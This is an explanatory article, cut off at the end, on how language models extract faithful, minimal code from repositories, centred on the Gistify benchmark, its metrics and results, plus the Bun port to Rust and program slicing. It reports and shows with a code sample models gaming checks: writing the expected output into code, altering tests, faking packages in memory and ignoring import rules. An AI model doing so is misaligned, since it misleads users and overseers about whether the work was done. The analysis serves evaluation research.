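# Faithful Code Transformation by Language Models: Executed Lines, Stubs, Hard-Coded Outputs and Changed Tests

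## The task and its rules

Faithful code transformation means changing the form of a program while keeping its behaviour and, as far as possible, its original text. Programmers do this when they split a long file in two or cut a large program down to the one part they need. Language models now do much of this work. People who give it to a model usually want their own code back in a smaller or tidier form, not a new program that happens to give the same answer, but it can be hard to tell the two apart.

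The clearest published version of the problem is Gistify, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for measuring models) from Microsoft Research and four American universities. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in *Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution*. A model receives a whole software project and one command, and must write a single small file that behaves as the project does when that command is run, using only code from the project.

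### A small repository

A price calculator for a shop is enough to show how the task works. It has three files. `shop/rates.py` holds tax rates in per cent:

```python
import json

RATES = {"uk": 20, "de": 19}

def rate(country):
    if country not in RATES:
        raise KeyError(country)
    return RATES[country]
```

`shop/price.py` adds the tax to a net price:

```python
from shop.rates import rate

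def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
    value = net * (100 + rate(country)) / 100
    if rounding:
        return round(value, 2)
    return value
```

`test_price.py` checks one price:

```python
from shop.price import gross

def test_gross():
    assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0
```

Together the files form a repository, or codebase, which is the folder that holds a project's code, usually with a history of every change. Real repositories are far larger. Lee and colleagues note that even a moderately sized one contains more text than a model can take in at once, so the model has to search for the parts it needs.

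The example is in Python. *Modules*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, defines a module as a file of definitions and statements. An import makes the contents of one module available in another. For example, `from shop.rates import rate` lets `price.py` use the function `rate`. The line `import json` imports a module from the standard library, which comes with Python. Nothing in `rates.py` uses `json`, and such unused imports are common in real code.

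Python executes a module's statements the first time a program imports it, so the line `import json` runs even though it serves no purpose here. A function definition is also a statement, but executing it only records the function's name. The body runs only when other code calls the function.

A unit test is a short function that runs one piece of a program and checks the result. The check itself is usually an assertion, the word `assert` followed by a condition. If the condition is false, Python raises an `AssertionError` and the test fails. Programmers run their tests with a tool such as pytest, and a pytest command can pick out a single test by giving the file name and the function name with two colons between them:

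```
pytest test_price.py::test_gross
```

This is the example's entry command, the only command whose behaviour the new program must reproduce. When it runs, `gross` receives 50 and `"uk"`, `rate` returns 20, and 50 × 120 / 100 gives 60.0. Rounding to two decimals doesn't change the result, and the test passes. The execution trace is the record of which functions or lines ran, in order.

A coding agent is a language model that works over many steps, using tools to search a repository, read and edit files, and often run commands. Lee and colleagues tested models in three agent set-ups. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has only a command line, while SWE-agent and GitHub Copilot provide more tools.

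### Inputs, output and requirements

A Gistify task has two inputs, a container image and the entry command. The image packages the repository with the software it depends on, so that the code runs the same way on every machine. Any command would do in principle, but Lee and colleagues used existing tests because their outcomes are known. They took the tests from widely used Python projects such as flask, pylint and scikit-learn, and from debug-gym, a newer project of their own. They left out tests that depend on relative file paths or on a module's fixed location, because moving code into a new file could break those tests for reasons unrelated to the model's work.

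The output is one file, which the prompt names `concise.py`. Lee and colleagues call it a "gistified file"; "extracted file" is the plainer term. It has to meet four requirements:

- It is self-contained, so it runs without the rest of the repository.
- It behaves as the original repository does under the entry command.
- It is minimal, with no code that the command does not need.
- Its code comes from the repository, with nothing invented.

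Three measurements follow from these rules. Execution fidelity is pass or fail, and a file passes if it runs and gives the same results as the original. The line execution rate is the share of the file's counted lines that run. The line existence rate is the share of lines that also appear in the matching part of the original code.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the task with a simplified piece of requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. A test uses a class that one of the library's files simply re-exports from the standard library. It also uses an adapter class from a second file, which calls a login helper in a third. The extracted file contains the helper and the classes one after another, with a single import from the standard library remaining. The illustration mistakenly gives the test's call to `mount` one argument before the extraction and two after it, a change the task's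 rules would not allow a model to make.

### Uses of an extracted file

Programmers spend much of their time trying to understand code that other people wrote. *Understanding Codebase like a Professional* (2026), a paper from a conference on program comprehension, describes this as still difficult for both novices and experienced developers when the codebase is large and time is short, even with a language model's help. A common way to start is to pick one command and follow what it does. An extracted file records the result, so someone who wants to know how the shop computes a price can read nine lines in one place and skip everything else.

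The file can also help with debugging, because a person or an agent looking for a fault has less to read once the unrelated code is gone. Another use is to extract one function from a project without the heavy dependencies of the whole project. Microsoft (2025) also proposes code review. All of these uses are still proposals. Lee and colleagues built and measured the files but left their use to future work.

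A program can do some of this extraction without a language model. In the preprint of *Gistify!*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) point to two earlier projects that isolate functions from a repository by following the static call graph, a map of which function can call which, made without running the code. Those projects' developers acknowledged that the method fails on some functions, such as those with very many dependencies, and discarded those cases. Lee and colleagues keep such cases because their difficulty makes them informative. They want to find out whether a model understands what a repository does when it runs, and the small file is evidence of that understanding.

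A capable model could read the shop's test and write a correct tax function from memory instead of copying the original code. Lee and colleagues rule this out because they do not want to measure the ability to produce "arbitrary code that happens to satisfy the command". Copying also matters to anyone who wants to debug the original, since a fault in `price.py` would not show up in a function the model wrote from memory.

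### The seven rules of the prompt

The prompt turns the four requirements into seven rules. In paraphrase:

1. Copy in the internal code. Every function, class and top-level statement of the repository that runs under the entry command goes into the new file. The file may not import any of the repository's own modules.
2. Remove what does not run. Unused functions, classes, variables, imports and branches all go, as long as the result is still valid Python.
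3. Leave the remaining lines as they are. The model may not reword them, reformat them or add lines of its own, unless the file would otherwise be invalid. It may change indentation, delete an `else` that has become empty, or adapt the structure of an error-handling block.
4. Keep imports of outside code. Libraries that do not belong to the repository stay as imports, and the model does not copy their contents.
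5. Take no shortcuts. The model may not put a stand-in in the place of an external module or alter such a module while the program runs. It may not rewrite a third-party library or add a new one. Writing the expected output into the code breaks this rule, and so does swapping the test's logic for something simpler.
6. Preserve the test. Only its imports may change. Printed output, errors and the exit code (the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends) must match the original run.
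7. Do not run the code. The model has to work out by reading which lines the command would execute.

The ban on running code has more to do with the experiment's design than with what makes a file faithful. Lee and colleagues wanted to test reasoning about execution, so in their default setting they also removed the tools for running Python and pytest, then restored them in a second series of runs. A programmer working on a real project would have no reason to impose such a ban, and no one can tell from the finished code whether the model ran anything.

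Some of the rules conflict. Rule 2 tells the model to delete unused imports, such as the shop's `import json`. But rule 4, read literally, lets the model remove only dependencies that come from the repository itself, and `json` belongs to the standard library. Deletion is the better reading, because when Lee and colleagues later asked three engineers to compare pairs of extracted files, the written instructions said a minimal file should have no unused imports. The literal wording of rule 4 would still support keeping the line.

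Rule 5, on stand-ins, also has a gap because it mentions only external modules. A model that replaced the shop's own `rates.py` with a fake would not break rule 5, though it would break the rules on copying internal code and on adding no new lines.

### A faithful extracted file

Applied to the shop, the rules give this `concise.py`:

```python
RATES = {"uk": 20, "de": 19}

def rate(country):
    return RATES[country]

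def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
    value = net * (100 + rate(country)) / 100
    if rounding:
        return round(value, 2)

def test_gross():
    assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0
```

The three original files have fifteen lines of code between them, leaving out blanks, and the extracted file has nine. Six lines are gone:

| Deleted line | Did it run? | Reason for deleting it |
|---|---|---|
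| `import json` | yes | nothing uses the module |
| `if country not in RATES:` | yes | its body is gone |
| `raise KeyError(country)` | no | `"uk"` is in the table of rates |
| `from shop.rates import rate` | yes | `rate` is now in the same file |
| `return value` | no | the function has already returned the rounded value |
| `from shop.price import gross` | yes | `gross` is now in the same file |

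Four of the six deleted lines did run, so a model cannot produce this file just by deleting the lines missing from the trace. For example, Python runs `if country not in RATES:`, finds the condition false and skips the `raise` beneath it. Once the `raise` is gone, the `if` cannot stay on its own, because the grammar in Python's *Compound statements* requires a body under every such line. A model could add `pass`, Python's do-nothing statement, but that line would not come from the repository, so deleting both the `if` and the `raise` is cleaner.

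Some code stays that a more aggressive edit might remove. The test doesn't use the German rate, but it is on the same line as the British rate, and removing it would mean rewriting a line that ran. The line `if rounding:` stays because both it and its body ran.

The extracted file is not a general replacement for the shop's code. In the original, `gross(50, "uk", rounding=False)` returns 60.0. In the extracted file, the same call ends without reaching a `return` statement, so it gives `None`, Python's value for "nothing". This breaks no rule, since the entry command never switches rounding off. The extracted file also omits the explicit `raise KeyError` for unknown countries, but looking one up in `RATES` still raises that error.

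### Right, wrong, and passing while breaking a rule

The file above is correct because it passes the test and follows the rules. If the model omits the `RATES` line, `rate` stops with an error when the test calls it. A file that still contains `from shop.rates import rate` is less obviously wrong, because it works when the `shop` folder is beside it and breaks anywhere else.

A file can also pass the test and break a rule:

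```python
def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
    return 60.0

def test_gross():
    assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0
```

The file contains no tax calculation. Instead, the model wrote the expected result into the code, which is called a hard-coded output. The unchanged test still passes, every line runs, and the file is less than half the length of the faithful one. Hard-coding the output is a shortcut, meaning a way to pass the check that breaks a stated rule of the task. Other violations are less flagrant. A faithful extraction with `import json` left in also passes while breaking a rule, but nobody would call it cheating.

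Because such files exist, the task measures both skill and rule-following. Most coding benchmarks set a goal, typically passing certain tests, and accept any code that reaches it. Gistify's prompt also restricts how the model may reach the goal. A skilled model that ignored the rules could pass the shop's test in many ways, while a model that followed every rule but misread the trace would produce a file that crashes.

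Lee and colleagues tested four models from 2025. Even the best pairing of model and tools produced a working file only about 61 per cent of the time, and the models often broke rules that the prompt spelled out. They frequently altered the test, and some files built a fake copy of the repository's package in memory to get the test to run. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model overall, imported the original package against instructions more often than the other three did. This accounted for 13 of its 40 failures with SWE-agent.

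## What counts as the same behaviour

The faithful extracted file and the file with 60.0 written into it both pass the shop's test, so passing is only part of being faithful. It is the part that a computer can check most easily, and Gistify checks it with execution fidelity. Lee and colleagues define this measure for a command c, a codebase C and an extracted file G:

```
fidelity = 1   if runs(c, G) and out(c, G) = out(c, C)
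fidelity = 0   otherwise
```

Here `runs` is true if the command finishes without crashing, and `out` is its printed output and error traces. The comparison also covers which tests pass and fail. Before running the file, the grader restores its original test, so a model gains nothing by weakening the test.

Many pytest tests run several times with different values, and a file gets no credit unless it matches the original on all of them. Lee and colleagues looked at the files that passed at least one run. With SWE-agent, GPT-5's files in this group passed 88.8 per cent of their runs on average, compared with 72.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 49.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 usually either got a test nearly right or failed it completely.

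The formula can't be taken quite literally. The command changes from `pytest test_price.py::test_gross` to `pytest concise.py::test_gross`, and pytest prints the file's name and the run time, so a grader has to ignore such differences. Pytest also hides whatever a passing test prints, unless the user asks to see it. Matching output from a passing test may therefore mean little more than that the same test passed, and the strength of the check depends on the test's assertions.

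Speed and memory use are outside the definition. So are files that the program writes to disk, unless the test looks at them.

### One command, a test suite, all inputs

Two programs can behave alike on one command, on every test in a suite, or on every possible input. Each of these is a stronger requirement than the one before. Three calls to the shop's `gross` function show the difference:

| Version | `gross(50, "uk")` | `gross(10, "de")` | `gross(50, "uk", rounding=False)` |
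|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 11.9 | 60.0 |
| Faithful extracted file | 60.0 | 11.9 | `None` |
| File with 60.0 written in | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

All three versions return the same result for the entry command. A test suite that included a German price would expose the hard-coded file. But if a suite switched rounding off, the faithful file would fail and the hard-coded one would pass, because it happens to return the right number. Extra inputs help catch shortcuts only if they take the same path through the code as the entry command.

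No program can decide in every case whether two others agree on all inputs. Suppose someone adds a line to the shop's code:

```python
def gross_with_extra(net, country):
    mystery()
    return gross(net, country)
```

The function `mystery` prints nothing and changes nothing, but it may run forever. If it finishes, `gross_with_extra` gives the same prices as `gross`, and otherwise it never gives a price. A program that could tell whether any two functions behave the same could therefore tell whether any function finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every function. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Particular pairs are often easy to compare. For example, deleting `import json` from the shop clearly leaves every price unchanged.

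A general comparison would be wrong for this task even if it were possible, because a model that follows the rules deletes code that other inputs need. Gistify therefore requires the same behaviour on one command, which a grader can check by running it.

### Times, random numbers, paths and failing tests

Equality on one command is still hard to define when the original behaves differently from one run to the next. If `gross` printed the time of each sale, two runs of the unchanged shop would print different text, so the shop would not match itself under the formula. A grader can fix the clock, remove times from the output before comparing, or leave out such commands. Running the original twice is a quick way to find these commands.

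The standard way to make a program that uses random numbers repeatable is to start the generator from a fixed number, called a seed, so that it draws the same sequence every time. If someone shortening the code then deletes a line that draws a number, every later draw shifts, even if nothing used that number. A line that looks useless is therefore needed to keep the later draws the same.

Lee and colleagues expect Gistify to work with commands other than tests, but they write that non-deterministic execution "will need to be carefully addressed" and leave it to future work.

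Gistify avoids most problems with file paths by leaving out tests that depend on location. Python error traces are still a problem because they include the file and line where the error arose. An error from `shop/rates.py` would come from `concise.py` in the extracted version, with a different line number, and a strict comparison of traces would count that as a change.

A test that fails in the original should also fail in the extracted file. Suppose the shop's test wrongly required 61.0. Pytest would report the failed assertion and finish normally, so the command would still count as having run. A model that "repaired" the tax rate to make the test pass would score 0, as it should if the file is for debugging. The formula works less well if the original crashes before any test starts. Every extracted file then scores 0, because one that crashes in the same way fails the `runs` condition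 and one that doesn't crash has different output.

### How often the models succeeded

Lee and colleagues took 25 tests from each of six repositories. (Parts of the paper say five repositories, but an appendix gives the total as 150 tests.) They ran four models in each of the three agent set-ups, once with tools for running Python and once without. A run could last up to 50 steps, after which the grader took whatever file existed. Each model could hold at most 128,000 tokens (word fragments) and had one attempt per test.

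These are the percentages of tests for which the extracted file achieved execution fidelity:

| Agent set-up | Model | Without execution | With execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5-mini | 17.1 | 24.0 |
| | GPT-5 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5-mini | 30.9 | 45.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.7 | 46.0 |
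| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | GPT-5-mini | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 58.7 | 60.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.7 | 61.3 |

With 150 tests, chance can move a result near 60 per cent by about 8 points either way, so the top few scores are too close to rank. GPT-5-mini's range is far too wide to be chance. It succeeded on 17.1 per cent of tests with only a command line and on 58.0 per cent with Copilot's tools, where it did about as well as GPT-5. Lee and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini in SWE-agent on about 2,500 tests and got 46.4 per cent, close to the 45.3 per cent in the smaller sample.

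Being able to run code improved results in eleven of the twelve pairings, and the average gain across all twelve was 5.5 points. Three large gains account for most of that average. One of them, GPT-5's in SWE-agent, partly reflects an unusually poor result without execution, where Lee and colleagues found formatting problems in how the model rewrote the test. They had expected models to use execution tools more fully, for example by stepping through the program with a debugger, but did not see this. Across both settings, running code made up only 3.3 per cent of GPT-5's tool calls and 1.7 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 11.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's.

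All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. Nobody appears to have published Gistify results for a model released in 2026.

The nearest recent figures come from a different task, in *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), where agents modernise whole repositories and are checked with tests that do not depend on the implementation. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had the best result, passing 48.2 per cent of the tests. At least 95 per cent of every agent's programs built successfully, so compiling was much easier than getting the behaviour right. The choice of agent mattered here too. On tokei, a small project, Opus 4.5 passed 87.2 per cent of the tests in Claude Code and 3.6 per cent in another agent, OpenCode. These models are also older than the best of late 2026.

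### How the attempts failed

Lee and colleagues sorted failures in SWE-agent into four classes. The first is an import error, where the file still imports the original package. The second is a missing file, where the model ran out of steps or stopped before producing one. The third is a missing test function, where the file lacks the test that the command names or has the test's contents in some other form. The fourth is a runtime error, which covers everything that goes wrong once pytest starts, including output that differs from the original's.

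| Model | Import error | No file | Missing test function | Runtime error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 11 | 72 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 8 | 60 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

The table lists fewer failures than the success rates imply. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, failed about 65 of the 150 tests in each setting, but the table includes only 40 of its failures. The proportions are probably more informative than the totals.

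The two model families failed in different ways. More than three-quarters of GPT-5's failures were missing test functions, often because the model had moved the test's contents into a block that executes when the file is run as a script, so pytest found no test. When Lee and colleagues put the missing functions back, most of the files still failed, so the missing functions were usually not the only problem.

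Half of Claude Sonnet 4's failures were runtime errors. In one file extracted from flask, a library for building websites, a model kept the class `ConfigAttribute` but dropped the parent class named in its first line. Other code relied on a feature inherited from that parent, so Python stopped with a `TypeError`, even though the method shown from the class was intact.

Import errors are a different kind of failure, because a file with one may still work alongside the original package. The model scored 61.3 per cent, but it may therefore have understood the program in some of the cases it failed.

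### What helped and what made tests harder

Lee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of help in SWE-agent to find out what held the models back. They used 50 tests from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes.

| Help given | Execution fidelity (%) | Runs that hit the step limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 14.6 |
| Prompt: predict the execution trace, then copy along it | 48.0 | 0.0 |
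| Prompt: start at the test and read each definition in turn | 50.0 | 3.9 |
| RepoGraph, a searchable map of how lines of code refer to each other | 52.0 | 6.0 |
| The true execution trace | 56.0 | 0.0 |
| A full command line | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic run of the extracted file after each edit | 56.0 | 10.0 |

The true trace came from running the original test and listed, in order, the files and functions that the command used. The model therefore no longer had to work out which functions ran, but it still failed on 44 per cent of the tests. Much of the difficulty must lie in choosing the lines within each function and combining them in one file.

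Models that could run the extracted file after each edit did as well as those given the true trace, and slightly better than those given a full command line. In one published run, a model ran its file and got a pylint error about an unrecognised argument. It fixed the file, ran the original test and found the messages identical. Lee and colleagues think a full command line leads the model to explore until it runs out of steps. Microsoft also warns that more freedom is not always better.

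These differences are small. On 50 tests, the gap between 52 and 56 per cent is two tests, and the gap between 42 and 56 per cent is seven. All six kinds of help beat the same baseline, so one unlucky baseline run would make all of them look useful. In a further variant, supplying the text of the test function raised the score to 60 per cent.

Lee and colleagues found that success fell as the traces of pylint tests grew longer, whether they measured length by the number of function calls or by the number of files touched. The two measures can differ, since a loop may call one function thousands of times within the same file.

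They then built a harder set from the 30 most difficult tests on each of the two measures, drawn from pylint, scikit-learn and seaborn. The success rate on this set was 21 per cent, against 43 per cent for ordinary tests with the same mix of repositories. The paper gives the set's size as 57 tests, but its breakdown by repository totals 64. Two lists of 30 can't contain more than 60 different tests, so 57 is more likely to be right.

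Models without tools did worse than agents, even when Lee and colleagues gave them every file that the original run had opened. These models had to write the whole answer at once. Lee and colleagues left out tests whose files would not fit into the model's 128,000-token context window. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering helped only a little. They conclude that choosing files along the way works better than receiving them all at once. But the agents could also revise their work over many steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

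### The Bun port

Checking the transformation of a whole program takes more than one command, so programmers usually rely on the program's existing test suite. The largest well-documented case is Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

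Many of Bun's faults came from memory-management mistakes, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner wanted a mechanical port with as few changes in behaviour as possible. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, and two further copies checked each piece of new code for errors. The work took 11 days.

The port is in a different language, so it can't copy lines, and the evidence for its faithfulness has to come mainly from behaviour. Bun's tests suit this well because they are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and run on Bun itself, so the same tests work whether Bun is in Zig or Rust. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, after the full suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were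 actually running.

This showed that the Rust version gave acceptable answers for a very large number of specific inputs, far more than Gistify's single command, but the list was still finite. The agents also repaired the code until it passed each of these tests, so tests they had never seen would have been stronger evidence.

Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and broke because of it. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different:

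- A line that updated the development server's records was inside a check called `debug_assert!`. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, and the update disappeared with them. In the programmers' own debug builds it worked.
- When text in a certain encoding had an odd number of bytes, the Zig code ignored the last byte. The Rust code crashed.
- Claude had left a placeholder value in the code that stores long file names. The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects reached it.

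A test suite can miss all of these unless it includes the right input at the right size and runs on the right build.

The test suite also changed. A Hacker News commenter, xiphias2, objected that the port dealt with failing tests by changing them. Sumner called this false in the same thread, saying that the merge had changed 28 test files, mostly by adding tests, and that nobody had deleted or skipped an existing test or removed an assertion. Five of the new tests recorded known bugs and did not run.

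He described a change to a test that gave Bun's parser a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error. The Rust version uses less memory per level and read the file successfully, so the new test uses 200,000 levels. The two programs behave differently on the old input, though most users would call the difference an improvement.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raises a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough to catch those in a million lines of new Rust. Kelley has a long-standing grievance against Sumner, but the 19 regressions support him on this point. His argument is weaker as a criticism of the port's faithfulness, because an old bug that survives in the new version, though a fault in Bun, is behaviour the two versions share.

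Ordinary use supplied some of the evidence that the tests could not. In May, heise's *AI Porting* reported that users were soon filing problems that the Zig version did not have. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed", which is reassuring about the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses. The first numbered release in Rust followed on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced it together with many new features, so from then on a difference from the old version could be deliberate.

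## Executed lines and needed lines

A file that behaves correctly can still contain more code than the entry command uses. Someone could paste the shop's three files into one, delete the two imports that connected them, and stop there:

```python
import json

RATES = {"uk": 20, "de": 19}

def rate(country):
    if country not in RATES:
        raise KeyError(country)
    return RATES[country]

def gross(net, country, rounding=True):
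    value = net * (100 + rate(country)) / 100
    if rounding:
        return round(value, 2)
    return value

def test_gross():
    assert gross(50, "uk") == 60.0
```

This plain inlining passes the test, but it breaks Gistify's rule that the model must delete any code that does not run. The rule can be hard to apply because a program may run lines it doesn't need and depend on lines that never run.

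### Four properties of a line

- A line is reachable if some input could make the program run it.
- It is executed if the interpreter ran it at least once under the entry command.
- It is relevant if it influenced a chosen result, such as the price that the shop's test checks.
- It is needed if removing it changes the behaviour under the entry command or makes the program invalid.

Five lines of the inlined shop show that these properties differ:

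| Line | Reachable | Executed | Relevant to the price | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `value = net * ...` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `import json` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `if country not in RATES:` | yes | yes | yes | only while its body stays |
| `raise KeyError(country)` | yes | no | no | only while the `if` stays |
| `return value` | yes | no | no | no |

The country check is relevant because a different outcome would have stopped the function before it returned a tax rate. The program can still do without the check, but the `if` and the `raise` have to be removed together. Whether a line is needed therefore depends on what else is in the file.

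A program can also need a line that never runs:

```python
def discounts():
    return
    yield
```

No input can make Python reach the `yield`, but its presence makes the function a generator, so a loop can run over it and get no items. If someone deletes the `yield` line, the function returns `None`, and any loop over it stops with a `TypeError`.

The flask file that crashed because a class was missing its parent shows how small a needed piece of code can be. The model shortened the header `class ConfigAttribute(t.Generic[T]):` to `class ConfigAttribute:`. `Generic` exists mainly for type hints, which Python mostly ignores when it runs a program, so the parent looks unnecessary. However, it also allows other code to write a type in square brackets after the class name. Flask does this while it runs, and without the parent Python reported that the class was "not subscriptable". The header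 itself runs with or without the parent, so a list of executed lines would not have shown the model that the parent was needed.

### How a tracer records executed lines

Python's `sys.settrace` tells the interpreter to call a function of the programmer's choice whenever it enters a new piece of code or reaches a new line. A basic tracer stores the position each time:

```python
import sys

ran = set()

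def record(frame, event, arg):
    if event == "line":
        ran.add((frame.f_code.co_filename, frame.f_lineno))
    return record

sys.settrace(record)
```

For the shop's test, this records 13 of the 15 lines in the original three files, not counting lines from pytest and other libraries. Only `raise KeyError(country)` and `return value` are missing.

A set of positions is enough for deleting code, but other uses need the order of events or a count. For example, *LongReasonArena* (2025), a benchmark of long reasoning, measures how much work a program does by using `sys.settrace` to count each time a line runs. A three-line block in a loop that runs ten times counts as 30.

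The tracer records a whole line as executed even if only part of it mattered, as with the German tax rate in `RATES`. It also doesn't record why a line mattered. To find that out, a tool must know which values each step read and wrote, including inside libraries. Pei, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM as an Execution Estimator* that recording these values slows a Java program badly and is impossible for some libraries. Rerunning the program may not help either if its path depends on something like the time of day.

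RecovSlicing records only the application's own code and has a language model infer what happened inside the libraries. On three benchmarks, it found the step that had set a given value with 80.3, 91.1 and 98.3 per cent accuracy, against 39.0, 82.0 and 59.9 per cent for the best earlier tools. This accuracy is high enough to help with debugging, but if the tool were used to extract code, a wrong answer could lead to a needed line being deleted. Gistify keeps outside libraries as imports, so a trace that skips the libraries is enough to show which of the repository's own lines ran.

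### The line execution rate

Gistify uses the line execution rate, the share of counted lines that run, to measure how well a model has removed unused code. A program sorts the lines of the extracted file into six types: comments, blank lines, imports, definitions, control flow (such as `if` and `for`) and ordinary statements. Only imports and ordinary statements count. The paper's explanation lists definitions among the executable lines at one point, but its algorithm leaves them out.

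| Version of the shop | Counted lines | Ran | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inlining | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Faithful extracted file | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Faithful file with `import json` left in | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| File with 60.0 written in | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The third row shows that a file can reach a rate of 100 per cent and still contain lines it doesn't need, although Lee and colleagues write that this rate "means all lines are essential". An unused import still runs, and so does the assignment of an unused constant at the top of a file. If a file has some lines that never run, adding useless lines that do run raises its rate. The measure is better at finding unused functions, because the lines in their bodies count towards the total but never run.

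These are the average rates for the four models, combining the runs with and without execution tools:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.1 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |

GPT-5's files had the highest share of executed lines in all three set-ups, though about one counted line in six still never ran. Claude Sonnet 4 produced working files at least as often as GPT-5. The comparison between models is rough because the share can be calculated only for files that run. With mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini's 61.2 per cent comes from the roughly one-fifth of tests on which it succeeded, while GPT-5's 83.1 per cent comes from about half.

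Giving Claude Sonnet 4 the true trace for the 50 pylint tests helped it produce more working files and raised its line execution rate from 58.3 to 65.1 per cent. About a third of the counted lines still didn't run, probably because the trace didn't record individual lines.

Lee and colleagues leave out control flow and definitions because whether they run often depends on the input. This is a weak reason, because the same is true of any statement inside a branch. To check whether the exclusion matters, they gave the trace to Gemini 2.5 Pro and had it judge the excluded lines. The rates for SWE-agent fell for every model, by at most 1.3 points, and the order of the models did not change.

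They attribute the small effect to the rarity of these lines, which make up about 4.1 per cent of an extracted file. That figure seems low, since control flow and definitions make up eight of the 37 lines of code in the paper's own example of a successful file, and four of the nine in the shop's. The effect is more likely small because most of these lines do run, including the `def` lines of functions that nothing calls.

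The same successful file scored only 65.5 per cent. It comes from pylint and contains a function that works out which folder a package belongs to. The test supplies the right folder, so the function returns early and its loop for searching the parent folders never runs, but the model kept that loop too.

The score matches 19 of 29 counted lines. Of the ten missing lines, only five are statements that the test skips. The other five are probably descriptions inside functions and the later lines of multi-line statements, which a tracer doesn't always report separately. If so, the layout of the code lowered the score as much as the unused code did.

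### Static and dynamic slicing

Programmers had methods for cutting a program down long before language models. Mark Weiser described one of them, program slicing, in the early 1980s. A slice contains the statements that can affect a chosen value at a chosen place, and a static slicer finds them without running the program:

1. Choose the value. In the shop, this is the price that the assertion receives.
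2. Link each statement to those it depends on. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRepair*, define the two kinds of link. A data dependence runs from a statement that sets a variable to one that uses it, provided that nothing sets the variable again in between. A control dependence runs from a condition to the statements whose execution it decides.
3. Start at the chosen value, follow the links backwards and keep every statement on the way.

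In the inlined shop, a static slicer allows for both values of `rounding`, so it treats both `return` lines in `gross` as possible sources of the price. Both lines depend on `value`, which depends on `rate`. A slicer that takes errors into account also keeps the country check, so it removes only `import json`.

Dynamic slicing follows the same links through a recorded run. It starts where the assertion received 60.0 and keeps only the steps that contributed to that value. This removes `return value` and the `raise`, which did not run, and `import json`, which ran but had no effect on the price.

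| Selection | Lines kept, out of 13 | Valid Python? |
|---|---|---|
| Static slice | 12 | yes |
| Executed lines | 11 | no |
| Dynamic slice | 10 | no |
| Faithful extracted file | 9 | yes |

The executed lines and the dynamic slice both include `if country not in RATES:` without its body, so neither is a working program. Wu and colleagues don't need their dynamic slices to run, because they give them to a model to read when fixing bugs. They rebuild the surrounding classes and functions so that the model can follow the code.

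A slice also preserves only the value that someone chose. If the shop printed a receipt, a slice for the price would leave out the `print` line, so the output would change. A faithful extraction would need a slice for everything the command prints, every error it raises and every condition the test checks.

Finding a ready-made tool for dynamic slicing is also difficult, at least in Python. Le, Van and colleagues (2026), in *TestWeaver*, found no suitable library, so they re-implemented an older algorithm by Agrawal and Horgan and extended it to follow calls between functions.

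### Delta debugging

Delta debugging doesn't analyse dependencies. It deletes part of the program, runs a check, and keeps the deletion if the check still passes. Programmers mostly use it to shrink a program that triggers a bug, in which case the check is that the bug still occurs. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, describe its standard algorithm, ddmin:

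1. Split the program into two parts and check each part alone. If one passes, keep only that part and start again.
2. Otherwise, check the program with each part left out in turn. If a version passes, keep it, reduce the number of parts by one (but never below two), and go back to checking each part alone.
3. If nothing passes, double the number of parts and repeat. Stop when each part is a single piece and none can go.

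The example is an eight-line C program that should end by printing "Line 7" but prints "Line 10". Line 1 opens the program, and line 8 closes it and contains the mistake.

| Checks | Parts | What ddmin tries | Lines left |
|---|---|---|---|
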